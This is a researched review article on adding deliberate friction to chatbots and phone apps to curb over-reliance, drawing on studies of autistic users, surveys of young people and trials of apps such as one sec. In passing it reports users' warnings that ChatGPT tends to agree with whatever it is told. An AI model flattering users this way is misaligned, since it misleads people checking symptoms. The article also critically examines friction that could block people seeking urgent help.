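# Deliberate friction in chatbots as a safeguard against over-reliance: what the evidence shows and where it fails

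## What is designed friction, and what is it meant to prevent?

Designed friction is a delay, extra step, limit or interruption that a designer adds to a system so that people use it more deliberately. A familiar example is the pop-up box that makes people confirm that they want to quit a program. Researchers now propose similar obstacles for chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use chatbots for work and for facts, and some also use them to calm down or to get started on a task when they are stuck. The worry is that such easily available help leads people to trust wrong answers, or to need chatbots for things they could once do alone.

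Interface designers usually try to reduce effort, so adding obstacles goes against their normal practice. Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, lay out the standard reasoning that good designers remove difficulty because it frustrates people and frustrated people stop using the product. Behavioural science supplied another argument for making things easy. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a savings scheme that enrols workers automatically unless they opt out, which works because people tend to avoid effort. Chatbots reduce effort a great deal, since a person can type a brief request and immediately receive text that is ready to use, as Chen and Gero (2026) note in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*.

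When an interface is easy to use, people can stop noticing what they are doing. Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, argue that very smooth interfaces can encourage automatic behaviour that conflicts with a person's larger goals. Chen and Schmidt give the example of one-click shopping, which removes the moment in which a buyer might have reconsidered.

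### Microboundaries and the two modes of thinking

Cox and colleagues proposed the microboundary, a small obstacle just before an action that interrupts automatic behaviour. They compare it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still spend the money, but has to wait for the ice to melt, and may decide in the meantime that the purchase is a bad idea.

Their explanation comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological accounts that describe two modes of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people use it for most of daily life. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Someone who picks up a phone on a Saturday night, sees a work email and starts to answer it can do all of this using only System 1. Cecchinato and colleagues interviewed some office workers who had interrupted this sequence by keeping work email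 in a separate app. Opening that app is an extra step that takes a little attention, which gives the person a chance to ask whether they want to spend the evening this way but leaves them free to go ahead.

The 2016 paper bases its argument on earlier studies, which support it to varying degrees. In one experiment, people who copied numbers from a hard-to-read font made fewer errors, and the font did not measurably hinder them in completing the task. This supports the argument fairly directly, but only for copying numbers. The evidence from food diaries is less direct. People who keep one tend to lose weight, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the effort of logging each meal. But a diary also leaves a record to look back on, so the effort may not be what causes the weight loss.

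A lockout, which briefly freezes a screen before the person can continue, can make people check their work. But people switch to another task if it lasts too long, and barely notice it if it is too short. Friction meant to interrupt a habit can also become part of that habit if people encounter it many times a day. Gould and colleagues point to security warnings, which people see so often that they click through them routinely.

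*Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* describes broad agreement among psychologists that fast and slow modes of thinking exist, but continuing dispute over how they interact. In one model, slow thinking starts when needed to check what fast thinking has produced; in another, the two run at the same time and compete. A pause helps only if slow thinking takes over, which neither model guarantees. *Emotion Beyond Bias* explains that careful versions of the theory no longer equate fast thinking with emotion or error. Attributing distress to System 1, or fast thinking, is therefore not enough reason to slow a person down, because someone who seeks help quickly may be making a sound choice.

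### Where friction can go in a chatbot

Chen and Gero sorted 73 designs from earlier research and found three main ways to add friction. Designers can ask more of the user, for instance by refusing any request shorter than twenty words. They can restrict access to the answer, for instance by hiding it again after fifteen seconds. Or they can change what the chatbot returns, so that it replies with questions and never with a solution. Some designs are also cognitive forcing functions, which make people think for themselves before they can see or accept an AI's answer.

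These obstacles can be meant to change how people use a tool rather than to reduce how much they use it. A phone app that locks someone out of social media may have succeeded if the person puts the phone down. Chen and Gero, however, wanted people to keep using the chatbot and put more of their own thought into the exchange. They therefore dropped early designs that merely got in the way, such as shaking the text or replacing nouns with symbols. They also dropped a long wait before each reply because it risked feeling like a punishment.

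Chen and Schmidt's model of "positive friction" uses two axes to sort friction by purpose into four kinds. One axis runs from holding back an action to prompting one. The other runs from goals a person already has to possibilities the person has not noticed.

| | Serves a goal the person already has | Opens up other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds an action back** | "Saving me from myself": a waiting period before an impulsive act | "Questioning assumptions": a dialog box that interrupts autopilot |
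| **Sets an action going** | "Stimulating action": a commitment contract that makes someone accountable to others | "Deprioritizing efficiency": a slow checkout lane where shoppers can chat |

Word minimums and timed access mostly belong in the top row, because they suit people who need to restrain an impulse. People who cannot begin a task have the opposite problem. The friction most likely to help them is the kind at the bottom left, which adds a demand to prompt them to start. A designer who knows only that "friction helps" could easily choose the wrong kind.

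Chen and Schmidt also warn that more friction is not automatically better, and two of their cases show how it fails. Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while the car steered itself, a demand strong enough that some drivers fooled the sensor with weights or even oranges. ChatGPT displayed a line of text telling people to check important information, but the line was easy to ignore, and people went on believing references that ChatGPT had invented.

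### Friction, sludge and traps

Designed friction differs from bad design, such as a confusing menu, though both slow people down. Cox and colleagues illustrate the difference with video games, where a hard level and a clumsy interface both make progress difficult, but only the hard level is part of the experience the player came for.

Sludge is harder to separate from designed friction, because it is often deliberate too. The economist Richard Thaler took up the term in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), an editorial on how the tools that help people choose well can also make good choices harder. UChicago News gives the typical example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel.

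Scholars disagree about what counts as sludge, as Newall (2022) explains in *What is sludge?*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word for friction that comes between people and what they want, but accepts that some sludge does good by preventing rash acts. Thaler uses it only in a negative sense and includes practices other than friction, such as Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. Newall prefers to define sludge as any technique that influences people in ways that leave them worse off by their own judgment. For chatbots, it is more useful to define sludge narrowly, as friction that keeps people from something they want or are entitled to.

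A manipulative interface need not contain any obstacle. Designers call interfaces that lure people into choices they would not otherwise make "dark patterns". Newall describes a related case on gambling sites, where customers could set a monthly deposit limit from a menu that ran as high as £100,000. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy research group, replaced the menu with a blank box, the average limit fell by 40%. The menu was easier to use, and it favoured the gambling company. In Cox and colleagues' theory, dark patterns work by keeping people in System 1, while microboundaries work by moving them out of it.

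Whether an obstacle is designed friction or sludge depends on whose goal it serves. A wait that the user would endorse on reflection is designed friction, while the same wait added so that fewer people claim a refund is sludge. This test is easy to apply to a newspaper subscription but much harder to apply to a chatbot, because two users may disagree about whether a wait was welcome, and the same user may judge it differently at two in the morning and at breakfast. A delay added for people's benefit can also keep some of them from help they need. Gould and colleagues concede that their field has no clear definition of friction, and they leave open whether an obstacle has to work to count as friction.

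### Two senses of over-reliance

Friction is meant to prevent two kinds of problem, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*: a failure of judgement on one occasion and a pattern that builds up over time. They use "overreliance" only for the first, in which a person accepts a wrong answer or hands over a decision that the system should not make. The term describes what a person does, not how they feel, so a programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, whatever their general opinion of chatbots.

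Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" to describe people substituting a chatbot for their own judgement and learning, which can cause their skills to decay. Losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators seems to matter little, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues think language models are different because they affect skills that support so much else, such as reasoning, writing and handling emotion. They also describe an emotional form of overdependence, in which people become attached to a chatbot that gives them comfort or company, and this attachment may crowd out human relationships.

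Either harm can arise without the other. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT by people who identify as autistic. One user found ChatGPT so helpful with communication that they used it more and more, until they could not send an email without it. The account mentions no bad advice.

Friction that helps people catch wrong answers may do nothing to reduce their dependence on a chatbot. If a chatbot made people write down their own view before showing its reply, they might catch more of its mistakes, but they could still consult it on every question. A daily cap on messages reduces use but gives people no reason to weigh the answers they still receive. Chen and Gero draw a similar distinction from their own study. They suggest that making answers harder to reach may suit a designer who wants to curb habitual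 use, whereas people who need to understand an answer may gain more from friction in interpreting it or putting a response together.

Friction can also push people into the opposite error, underreliance, where they go without help that would have worked. Telling these outcomes apart is fairly simple when a question has a correct answer, but a request for comfort doesn't have one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such uses by whether the person reached their goal and whether their wellbeing held up, perhaps days or weeks later. They acknowledge that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is still limited, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures.

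### Seeking relief, and getting started

Friction is hardest to justify for two uses of chatbots. One is emotional regulation, which means influencing what emotions one has, how strong they are and how long they last, alone or with help. People do this all the time, sometimes with effort and sometimes without being aware of it, according to *Integrating emotion regulation and emotional intelligence traditions*. Phoning a friend after a bad day is a common example. Tran, Greenaway and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, class that as interpersonal regulation, in which people influence their own emotions through others. Someone who types to a chatbot to calm down is using it in place of a friend.

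The other use is executive support, which is help with starting, planning, ordering and finishing tasks. It is named after the executive functions, the mental control processes that keep thoughts, emotions and actions directed at a goal. *Executive functions in research and practice* presents an influential model with three core functions: suppressing automatic responses, updating what one holds in mind, and switching between tasks. Planning and problem solving build on these. Ma and colleagues describe how, when executive functions falter, a person may fully intend to do something but be unable to begin, stay focused or organize their thoughts.

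In both uses, much of the value comes from getting help with few words, few steps and no wait. One person in Ma and colleagues' collection typed seven words to ChatGPT: "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help". The person reported that it helped. A twenty-word minimum would have blocked the message.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless favour what they call beneficial friction. They suggest that a chatbot should have users outline a task before it generates anything, so that people keep the ability to plan. They have not yet tested this, and some users come to the chatbot for help with the outline itself. The theory of microboundaries has the same problem. An obstacle gives people a moment to override an automatic response, but overriding it is itself an executive function. People who are panicking, or who already struggle with executive control, may have little of it at that moment.

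Most experiments on friction have involved people who scroll out of habit, judge advice that is either right or wrong, or write short texts for a study. Participants who give up at the obstacle usually lose very little. These experiments don't show whether the idea carries over to people who want relief from distress or who need help to get started at all, and friction belongs in the chatbots those people use only if it does.

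## How do people rely on chatbots to calm down or to get started, and when is it too much?

Much of the evidence on these two uses comes from people who describe their own habits online. Ma and colleagues searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, and found 6,013. They used a language model to screen out news stories and other irrelevant posts, which left 3,984, and two researchers coded 162 posts by hand to check its work. The lead author then read the remaining posts and labelled the benefits and risks that people described. Posts about someone else, such as an autistic husband, were removed only at this stage, so the findings rest on somewhat fewer than 3,984 first-hand accounts.

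### Getting unstuck and calming down

About a quarter of the 239 labels for benefits concerned executive support. One person with "task paralysis" typed everything they had to do into ChatGPT and asked it to help prioritise. Others pasted in disordered thoughts and got back a clear version, or had ChatGPT break a large job into steps. One person liked not having to worry about starting or structuring, because "you just dump the input". People in these accounts mostly knew what they wanted to do and used ChatGPT to organise it.

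A further 19% of the labels concerned emotional regulation. These posts included the plea for help from a swimming pool and others about meltdowns and venting. Some of these people could have turned to friends or family but preferred ChatGPT because it would not take offence at a blunt reply and because they could stop masking (suppressing autistic traits to fit in). Others were afraid of wearing out the people they loved by repeatedly asking the same thing. Ma and colleagues note that this fear had kept some from seeking help at all, so without a chatbot they might not have asked anyone.

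Only 50 labels described risks. Some people warned that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever it is told, which is dangerous for anyone who is looking up symptoms or already suspects something. Others objected to its environmental impact or its use of other people's work, and at least one gave up its help for such reasons. Still others felt they were losing their own voice. The person who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT called this "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues think that success with ChatGPT taught such users to see their own words as inadequate.

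That is the paper's clearest account of dependence, and it concerns communication. Ma and colleagues also argue that people who hand over their planning to a chatbot may lose the ability to plan. This is a reasonable prediction, but the posts they quote do not describe it happening.

Social media posts have other limits as evidence. Ma and colleagues could not confirm that any of the posters were autistic or had written their posts without AI. Their sample also leaves out most people who do not speak, need a lot of daily support or rarely go online. The counts of 239 labels for benefits and 50 for harms do not mean that benefits outnumber harms by almost five to one. A label marks a kind of remark, and people who have quietly come to depend on a tool may not think to post about it.

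Research on other neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, is broadly consistent with these accounts. Choi and colleagues reported in 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, that autistic users valued ChatGPT for helping with everyday chores without judging them. A 2025 study by Carik and colleagues found neurodivergent people using language models for emotional reflection and self-acceptance. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) summarises a recurring complaint from that study, that the standard answers suited neurotypical people. Users therefore wrote their preferences and their neurotype into the chatbot's instructions. So some of the people who most want low-effort access already do extra work to get a usable answer.

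### How common is emotional use?

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for advice or support vary widely with the question asked. In a November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose. In American surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

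These numbers are compatible. A student who asks ChatGPT how to answer a hurtful message might count that as advice in one survey but not as mental health support in another. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* that someone who takes up AI for practical tasks can gradually become emotionally engaged with it. People may not notice this change, and a survey would then miss it. None of the figures includes executive support.

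The surveys give little reason to think chatbots have replaced human contact for most young people. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and nearly all the English students who used chatbots for mental health support also sought help elsewhere. Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI companionship affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Young people were more likely to scroll through online content than to use chatbots when lonely, with six in ten saying they often or always did so.

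### Does frequent use mean over-reliance?

Companies can easily measure how much someone uses a chatbot, so it is tempting to treat heavy use as a sign of trouble. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them. They compared the 74 who agreed with the rest on four measures: how long ago they had started, how often they used chatbots, how long a single session lasted, and how their use had changed.

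The groups differed only in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had grown. The typical participant who felt dependent used them several times a day and said that their use had "increased a lot". The typical participant in the other group used them several times a week, with a small increase. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups, yet some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours.

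There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Milton and colleagues counted only large differences between the groups, so they would have missed a modest effect of session length. Second, someone who opens ChatGPT eight times a day may call themselves dependent because they use it so often, in which case the correlation is little evidence of whether the habit is harmful. An autistic adult who checks a plan with ChatGPT before each chore would look the same on this measure as someone who can't make a decision alone.

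Other studies do link longer sessions to problems. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were associated with problematic use, and problematic use with loneliness. Milton and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The results do not directly contradict each other, because these studies looked at loneliness and problematic use, whereas the 290 young adults judged their own dependence. Session length may matter more when people use chatbots for companionship, which only five of the 74 participants who felt dependent mentioned as a reason for use.

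Milton and colleagues also gave participants questions from existing scales of AI dependence. Those who said they felt dependent still tended to disagree with the items, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The scales may measure the wrong thing, or people may depend on chatbots without thinking they rely on them too much, as most people do with electricity.

The scales do have serious faults. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that some treated "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" as synonyms while others distinguished between them. Many studies adapted questionnaires about social media or smartphones, and one borrowed items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Some items would also flag people who have no problem. For example, a person might agree that "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" simply because they find it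 useful.

The participants' own descriptions are more informative than their scores. Some described using chatbots to get started or calm down in ways that sound like over-reliance. One was "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI". Another felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a big emotion such as anxiety. Both felt unable to do something alone, which is closer to the definition of over-reliance than any count of messages.

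### Looking for over-reliance in conversations

Nguyen and colleagues studied what people typed rather than using questionnaires, which depend on what people notice about themselves. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, and they list 14 behaviours that might indicate it in a conversation. A separate list of 35 harms covers outcomes such as distress, lost confidence and damaged relationships. Because the lists are separate, they can check whether the behaviours and the harms occur together.

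They applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adults from Character.AI and Replika, two apps people use for companionship. They left out conversations that were purely role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed a listed behaviour, so the average is a poor guide to the typical user.

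Nearly all of the 63% comes from mild behaviours. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a real companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy, and the most frequent was telling it about one's private life. The behaviours closest to the definition were rare. Users claimed an exclusive bond with the chatbot in five conversations and expressed no need to talk to other people in five, and the two groups may overlap. Compulsive return to the chatbot appeared once, but it is hard to detect in conversations because people rarely say that they feel compelled to come back.

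The link between behaviours and harms is also weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues found that emotional dependence on the AI, one of the 14 behaviours, often occurred together with dependency, one of the 35 harms, but the two are almost the same thing. Some of the other harms had causes outside the chat that taking the chatbot away would not have fixed. One woman became distressed after her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. Another felt sad to be venting to an AI because it seemed that she had nobody else.

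Even so, the taxonomy is more useful than counting hours because it draws attention to people who let a chatbot decide whether their feelings are justified, or who withdraw from everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to a recurring combination of such behaviours rather than to any single one.

### Attachment and addiction

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean more than fondness. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. An activity counts as a behavioural addiction only if the person loses control over it, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or carries on despite real harm.

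Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of chatbots and social robots against these standards. They found meaningful bonds, but no demonstration of true attachment or of a distinct addiction, Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. One study surveyed students who used Replika, and 90% of them felt moderate to high social support from it. Feeling supported is a real benefit, but it is only part of attachment. On the strict definition, using a chatbot for reassurance or to manage one's mood is not in itself a disorder.

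The review cannot rule out addiction because the records of its original search were lost, its set of studies is incomplete by its own account, and it covers work going back to 2010, long before today's chatbots. It is best read as a finding about the quality of the evidence.

Others think the addiction framework does fit. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue from early clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, in rare cases to the point of psychotic symptoms. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who reported that a chatbot dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit. The most common type was immersion in fictional role-play, which is quite different from asking a chatbot for help. These accounts make it plausible that some people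 lose control of their use, but they don't show how many do or that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition.

The addiction framework fits emotional regulation poorly. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions posted on Reddit. One sign is mood modification, which they define as using the companion for emotional regulation. By that definition, anyone who uses a chatbot to calm down shows a sign of addiction, as would anyone who phones a friend to feel better.

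A more useful sign on their list is disruption of the person's relationships and goals. They inferred it more often when the chatbot acted as a coach, even though people credited coaches with personal growth and help with tasks. Executive support from a chatbot may therefore carry risks that get less attention than those of romance with one. But they inferred the disruption from Reddit posts, and people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to seek out a coach.

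### Like glasses, or like scaffolding?

Suppose someone plans every day with ChatGPT, gets more done than before and cannot manage without it. Whether this is over-reliance depends on what the help is for. Ma and colleagues see it as a scaffold that should be removed once the person has built up the skill. They propose "beneficial friction" because they worry that the help could become a "permanent prosthetic". The opposing view is that support for executive function is like a pair of glasses, which a short-sighted person isn't expected to learn to do without.

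The argument for using a chatbot as a scaffold, a support that is gradually removed, is that people learn to plan by planning, including when it goes badly, and a chatbot that does the work takes away that practice. This matters most for young people. Milton and colleagues chose to study people aged 18 to 25 partly because they are at a transitional point in life, and they argue that losing a sense of competence can hold back a person's development. Someone who can start work only with ChatGPT is also stuck whenever the service is down, the price goes up or a new version answers differently.

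The case for relying on a chatbot long term starts from disability. If a person's difficulty with starting tasks is permanent, years of practice may bring little improvement, and they will spend much of their effort struggling to begin. On this view, what matters is whether they pay the rent and get their work done. Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal to judge such uses by whether people reach their goals and stay well is consistent with this view, because it does not require anyone to manage alone. It would also be strange to make disabled people prove that they are becoming less disabled as a condition of using a tool that helps them.

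The comparison with glasses has weak points, however. Glasses only correct vision, but a chatbot that puts a person's tasks in order also influences what they decide to do, and it can be wrong. Its maker may also profit from heavier use.

Much of the disagreement is about what a person would do without the chatbot. A student who would otherwise have drafted a plan, however poor, loses practice by having the chatbot do it. Someone with task paralysis might have produced no plan at all, so they lose little. They may even gain practice at the later parts of the task, which they can't reach without getting started. Whether the same request to ChatGPT is over-reliance or useful help can therefore differ between people, and between one person's good and bad days.

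Evidence on skill loss does not settle when reliance is too much. Several of Milton and colleagues' participants felt their abilities slipping. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code noticed their own coding skills beginning to atrophy. Another participant knew they could learn new things without a chatbot but still felt almost helpless when they didn't have one. The second account describes a loss of confidence. That can stop a person from acting as surely as a loss of skill can, but a few successes without the chatbot might repair it.

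Dagnino and colleagues conclude that the 37 studies they reviewed suggest skills erode and performance worsens when AI is unavailable, though two studies of students' actual skills reached contrasting results. They also cite research outside their review in which students with AI tools answered more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. This is good evidence that AI can get in the way of learning something new, but weaker evidence that adults lose what they already know.

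Most of the studies in the review were surveys taken at a single point in time, and more than half involved college or university students. Such surveys can't show whether reliance on AI weakens skills or weak skills lead people to rely on AI. The second explanation is especially likely for people with executive difficulties, because those difficulties are why they use the tool. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how well these people plan and start tasks unaided, follow them through months of chatbot use, and then retest them without the chatbot, alongside similar people who never had it.

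## What has friction done to phone and social media habits?

Researchers have tested designed friction for longer and with more people on phones than on chatbots. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) reviews digital self-control tools, which are software that people use to limit their own use of devices. These tools include timers, blockers, reminders and apps that put an obstacle in front of other apps. The review cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits.

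One of the best-studied tools is an app called one sec. Users choose the apps they want to open less, such as Instagram. When they try to open one of these apps, a pop-up shows a message inviting them to reconsider, makes them wait a few seconds and offers a button to back out.

### A short wait and a way out

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people for six weeks. When the app's pop-up made them wait before opening a target app, they backed out 36% of the time on average. By the end, they were trying to open the target apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, these changes cut openings by 57%. The fall in attempts is more interesting because an attempt comes before the pop-up. Either the habit of reaching for the app had weakened, or people remembered the wait and didn't bother. Participants also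 reported being more satisfied with how they used these apps.

The field study compared people only with their own earlier behaviour, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, since people may well install such an app when their habit is at its worst. The researchers also have a stake in the result. Riedel developed the app, and the one sec website lists Grüning as the app's lead scientist. Both worked on the two other large studies of the app described below, which means much of the evidence on phone friction comes from one product and people close to it.

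Grüning and colleagues tested which part of the pop-up was effective in an online experiment where 500 people could watch viral clips from social media. The button for backing out reduced watching the most. The wait also reduced it, but the message did not.

This result fits poorly with the theory of microboundaries, which holds that an obstacle works by giving people a moment to think. Explicitly inviting people to think had no effect, and the largest effect came from a button. Leaving Instagram normally means abandoning something already begun, but the button made leaving as easy as carrying on. In that respect it resembles automatic enrolment in a savings scheme.

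Reflection may still play a role, because having to choose between two buttons may make people consider what they want more effectively than a sentence they can ignore. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that designers can get people to reflect just by telling them to.

### Waiting, planning and reflecting

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The authority logged their social media use for two weeks and then gave each of them one of three versions of one sec for four weeks:

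- **Waiting:** an animation prompted them to take a deep breath for six seconds, after which they could go ahead or back out.
- **Planning:** they set a slider to show how long they meant to stay. When the time ran out, they had to complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern, to get more.
- **Reflection:** they answered two questions, about why they wanted to open the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time they opened it.

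Waiting cut daily use by 36% and planning cut it by 31%, while reflection made little difference. For someone who had been spending three hours a day, either cut saves about an hour. Both reductions appeared immediately and lasted all four weeks.

The experiment had no group without friction, but the reflection group partly serves as a control. If the time of year or awareness of being monitored had caused the decline, use should have fallen in that group too. The experiment is less useful for judging reflection, because that group encountered its obstacle a fifth as often as the others did.

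All three versions let the teenagers back out of opening an app. The planning group did not have to wait before opening one, yet it cut its use nearly as much as the waiting group. This fits the finding that the option to back out matters more than a delay, although the time limits and tasks probably contributed too.

The waiting group had 59% fewer sessions, but the average session was 40% longer. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, an academic account of the same experiment, treats this as a sign that deliberate use was replacing automatic checking, but there are simpler explanations. If every session starts with a six-second wait, it makes sense to start fewer and stay longer. The wait may also have put people off their shortest sessions, which would raise the average even if nobody stayed longer.

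A wait before opening a chatbot might lead people to check it less often but have longer conversations, and studies have linked long sessions to loneliness.

Planning helped teenagers with low self-control more, cutting their use by 36%, compared with 25% for those with high self-control. The gap between teenagers with high and low scores for social media addiction was similar. Waiting worked about equally well for all these groups. The heaviest users cut back most, by 42% with waiting, but people selected for an unusually heavy fortnight tend to drift back towards their normal level anyway.

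### Grey screens and time limits

Friction can also make a phone less appealing without interrupting the user. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023) randomly assigned 112 people to switch their phones to greyscale, commit to time limits or simply monitor their use. Greyscale reduced screen time immediately compared with monitoring. Time limits had a smaller effect that took longer to appear. Because greyscale doesn't prompt users to reconsider, it probably works by making photos and videos duller. It would do little to a chatbot, because a chatbot's appeal lies in the text.

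Reminders tied to a time limit can reduce app use when people set the limit themselves. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to an app called Wellspent or to no intervention. Wellspent users chose how long they could spend on an app before a dismissible full-screen reminder appeared. They spent about 29 minutes less per day than the control group on the app they found most problematic. Only 45 people supplied the screen-time figures behind this estimate, and at least one author was affiliated with Wellspent's maker.

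Users stopped within a minute after only about a third of Wellspent's reminders, but 78% kept using it in the final week, when it was optional. Platforms' own reminders seem to do less. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority notes that TikTok's daily time-limit reminders appear to have had minimal effects on teenagers, so similar reminders in chatbots may not do much either.

Using social media less did not generally make people feel better. Zimmermann and Sobolev found no immediate effect on wellbeing or academic performance. In the Wellspent trial, scores for problematic social media use, which cover things like harm to work or studies, did not fall significantly. An earlier paper on that trial reported no overall effect on wellbeing or stress, though stress fell among people who began with highly problematic phone use. The Danish teenagers cut their use by about a third but reported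 no change in wellbeing or in how much control they felt they had.

Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues describe the wider literature similarly in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*. They describe the results of individual studies as mixed and cite a meta-analysis which found that control tools may be linked to lower smartphone use but did not address whether disconnecting is enough to improve digital wellbeing.

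An hour less on TikTok is a success for someone who just wants more free time in the evening, but it is not enough if the aim is to prevent over-reliance. These trials show that friction can change how often people do something, but they give little evidence that it makes people less dependent or better off. They also give little sign that cutting back hurt anyone, though people may miss a chatbot that gives them practical or emotional help more than they miss scrolling.

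### How the effect wears off

Many of these studies are too short to show whether friction keeps working. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which evaluations of self-control tools lasted 3.22 weeks on average. The 2024 study used past records from 1,039 existing users of the app one sec, covering an average of 13.4 weeks and about 1.3 million attempts to open an app.

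Attempts to open apps fell steeply at first and levelled off after about 20 days. Over the same period, people became less likely to back out when the pop-up appeared. Haliburton and colleagues see this as a shift towards intentional use, in which people stopped opening apps absent-mindedly and the remaining attempts were deliberate. Several users described this shift, including one who said they now usually had an objective when they tapped on an app.

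The same pattern could also reflect habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly, such as a security warning. After a couple of months, one user of the app one sec had grown so used to the wait that it "doesn't stop me as much as it did at the start". The records show that people went ahead but not why, so we can't tell considered decisions from a new reflex, though both probably occurred in different people.

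About 27% of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records, which Haliburton and colleagues interpret as a break from the tool. Breaks were most likely to begin on a Friday and end on a Sunday. Attempts to open apps rose sharply just before a break and were high again just after it, then fell within hours. The researchers conclude that the effect lasts only while the friction is in place, but that occasional breaks do no lasting damage.

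This is weaker evidence of relapse than it may seem. The app recorded nothing during the gaps, so nobody knows how much people used Instagram then, and some may not have opened it at all. The method also partly explains the peaks before and after each gap. Each gap begins and ends with an attempt to open an app, and such attempts tend to come in bursts, so the surrounding hours will show many attempts whatever happens during the gap.

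Haliburton and colleagues also could not count people who had given up on one sec, because they recruited through a banner inside the app. Some people keep an app but disable its friction. Peña-Albert and colleagues studied Detox, which briefly blocks social media after a period of continuous use. Of 472 people who checked in with it daily, 252 had switched off the block or set the threshold too high for it ever to trigger. The researchers invited 138 of them to turn it back on, and 46% agreed. Sathya and Nakagaki (2026) argue in *Attention Nooks* that even when an obstacle stays in place, new habits inevitably form around it until it no longer has any practical effect.

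Some people abandon friction because they resent it. Psychologists call the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom "reactance". Researchers can measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I don't want the intervention to tell me what to do". Even friction people chose can annoy them. One Wellspent user found the reminders irritating while enjoying social media in moderation, and postponed them whenever they wanted to stay longer.

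Habituation and reactance are hard to prevent together. Making an obstacle stronger may stop people from ignoring it, but also gives them more reason to resent it. Gradual friction is meant to prevent both by starting gently and becoming harder to ignore.

Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can’t Stop*, tested friction for seven days on 104 people who scrolled through short videos. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, an app randomly showed a pop-up suggesting a break, covered the screen with a growing number of dark spots, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. The spots and vibrations reached full strength after about three and a half minutes.

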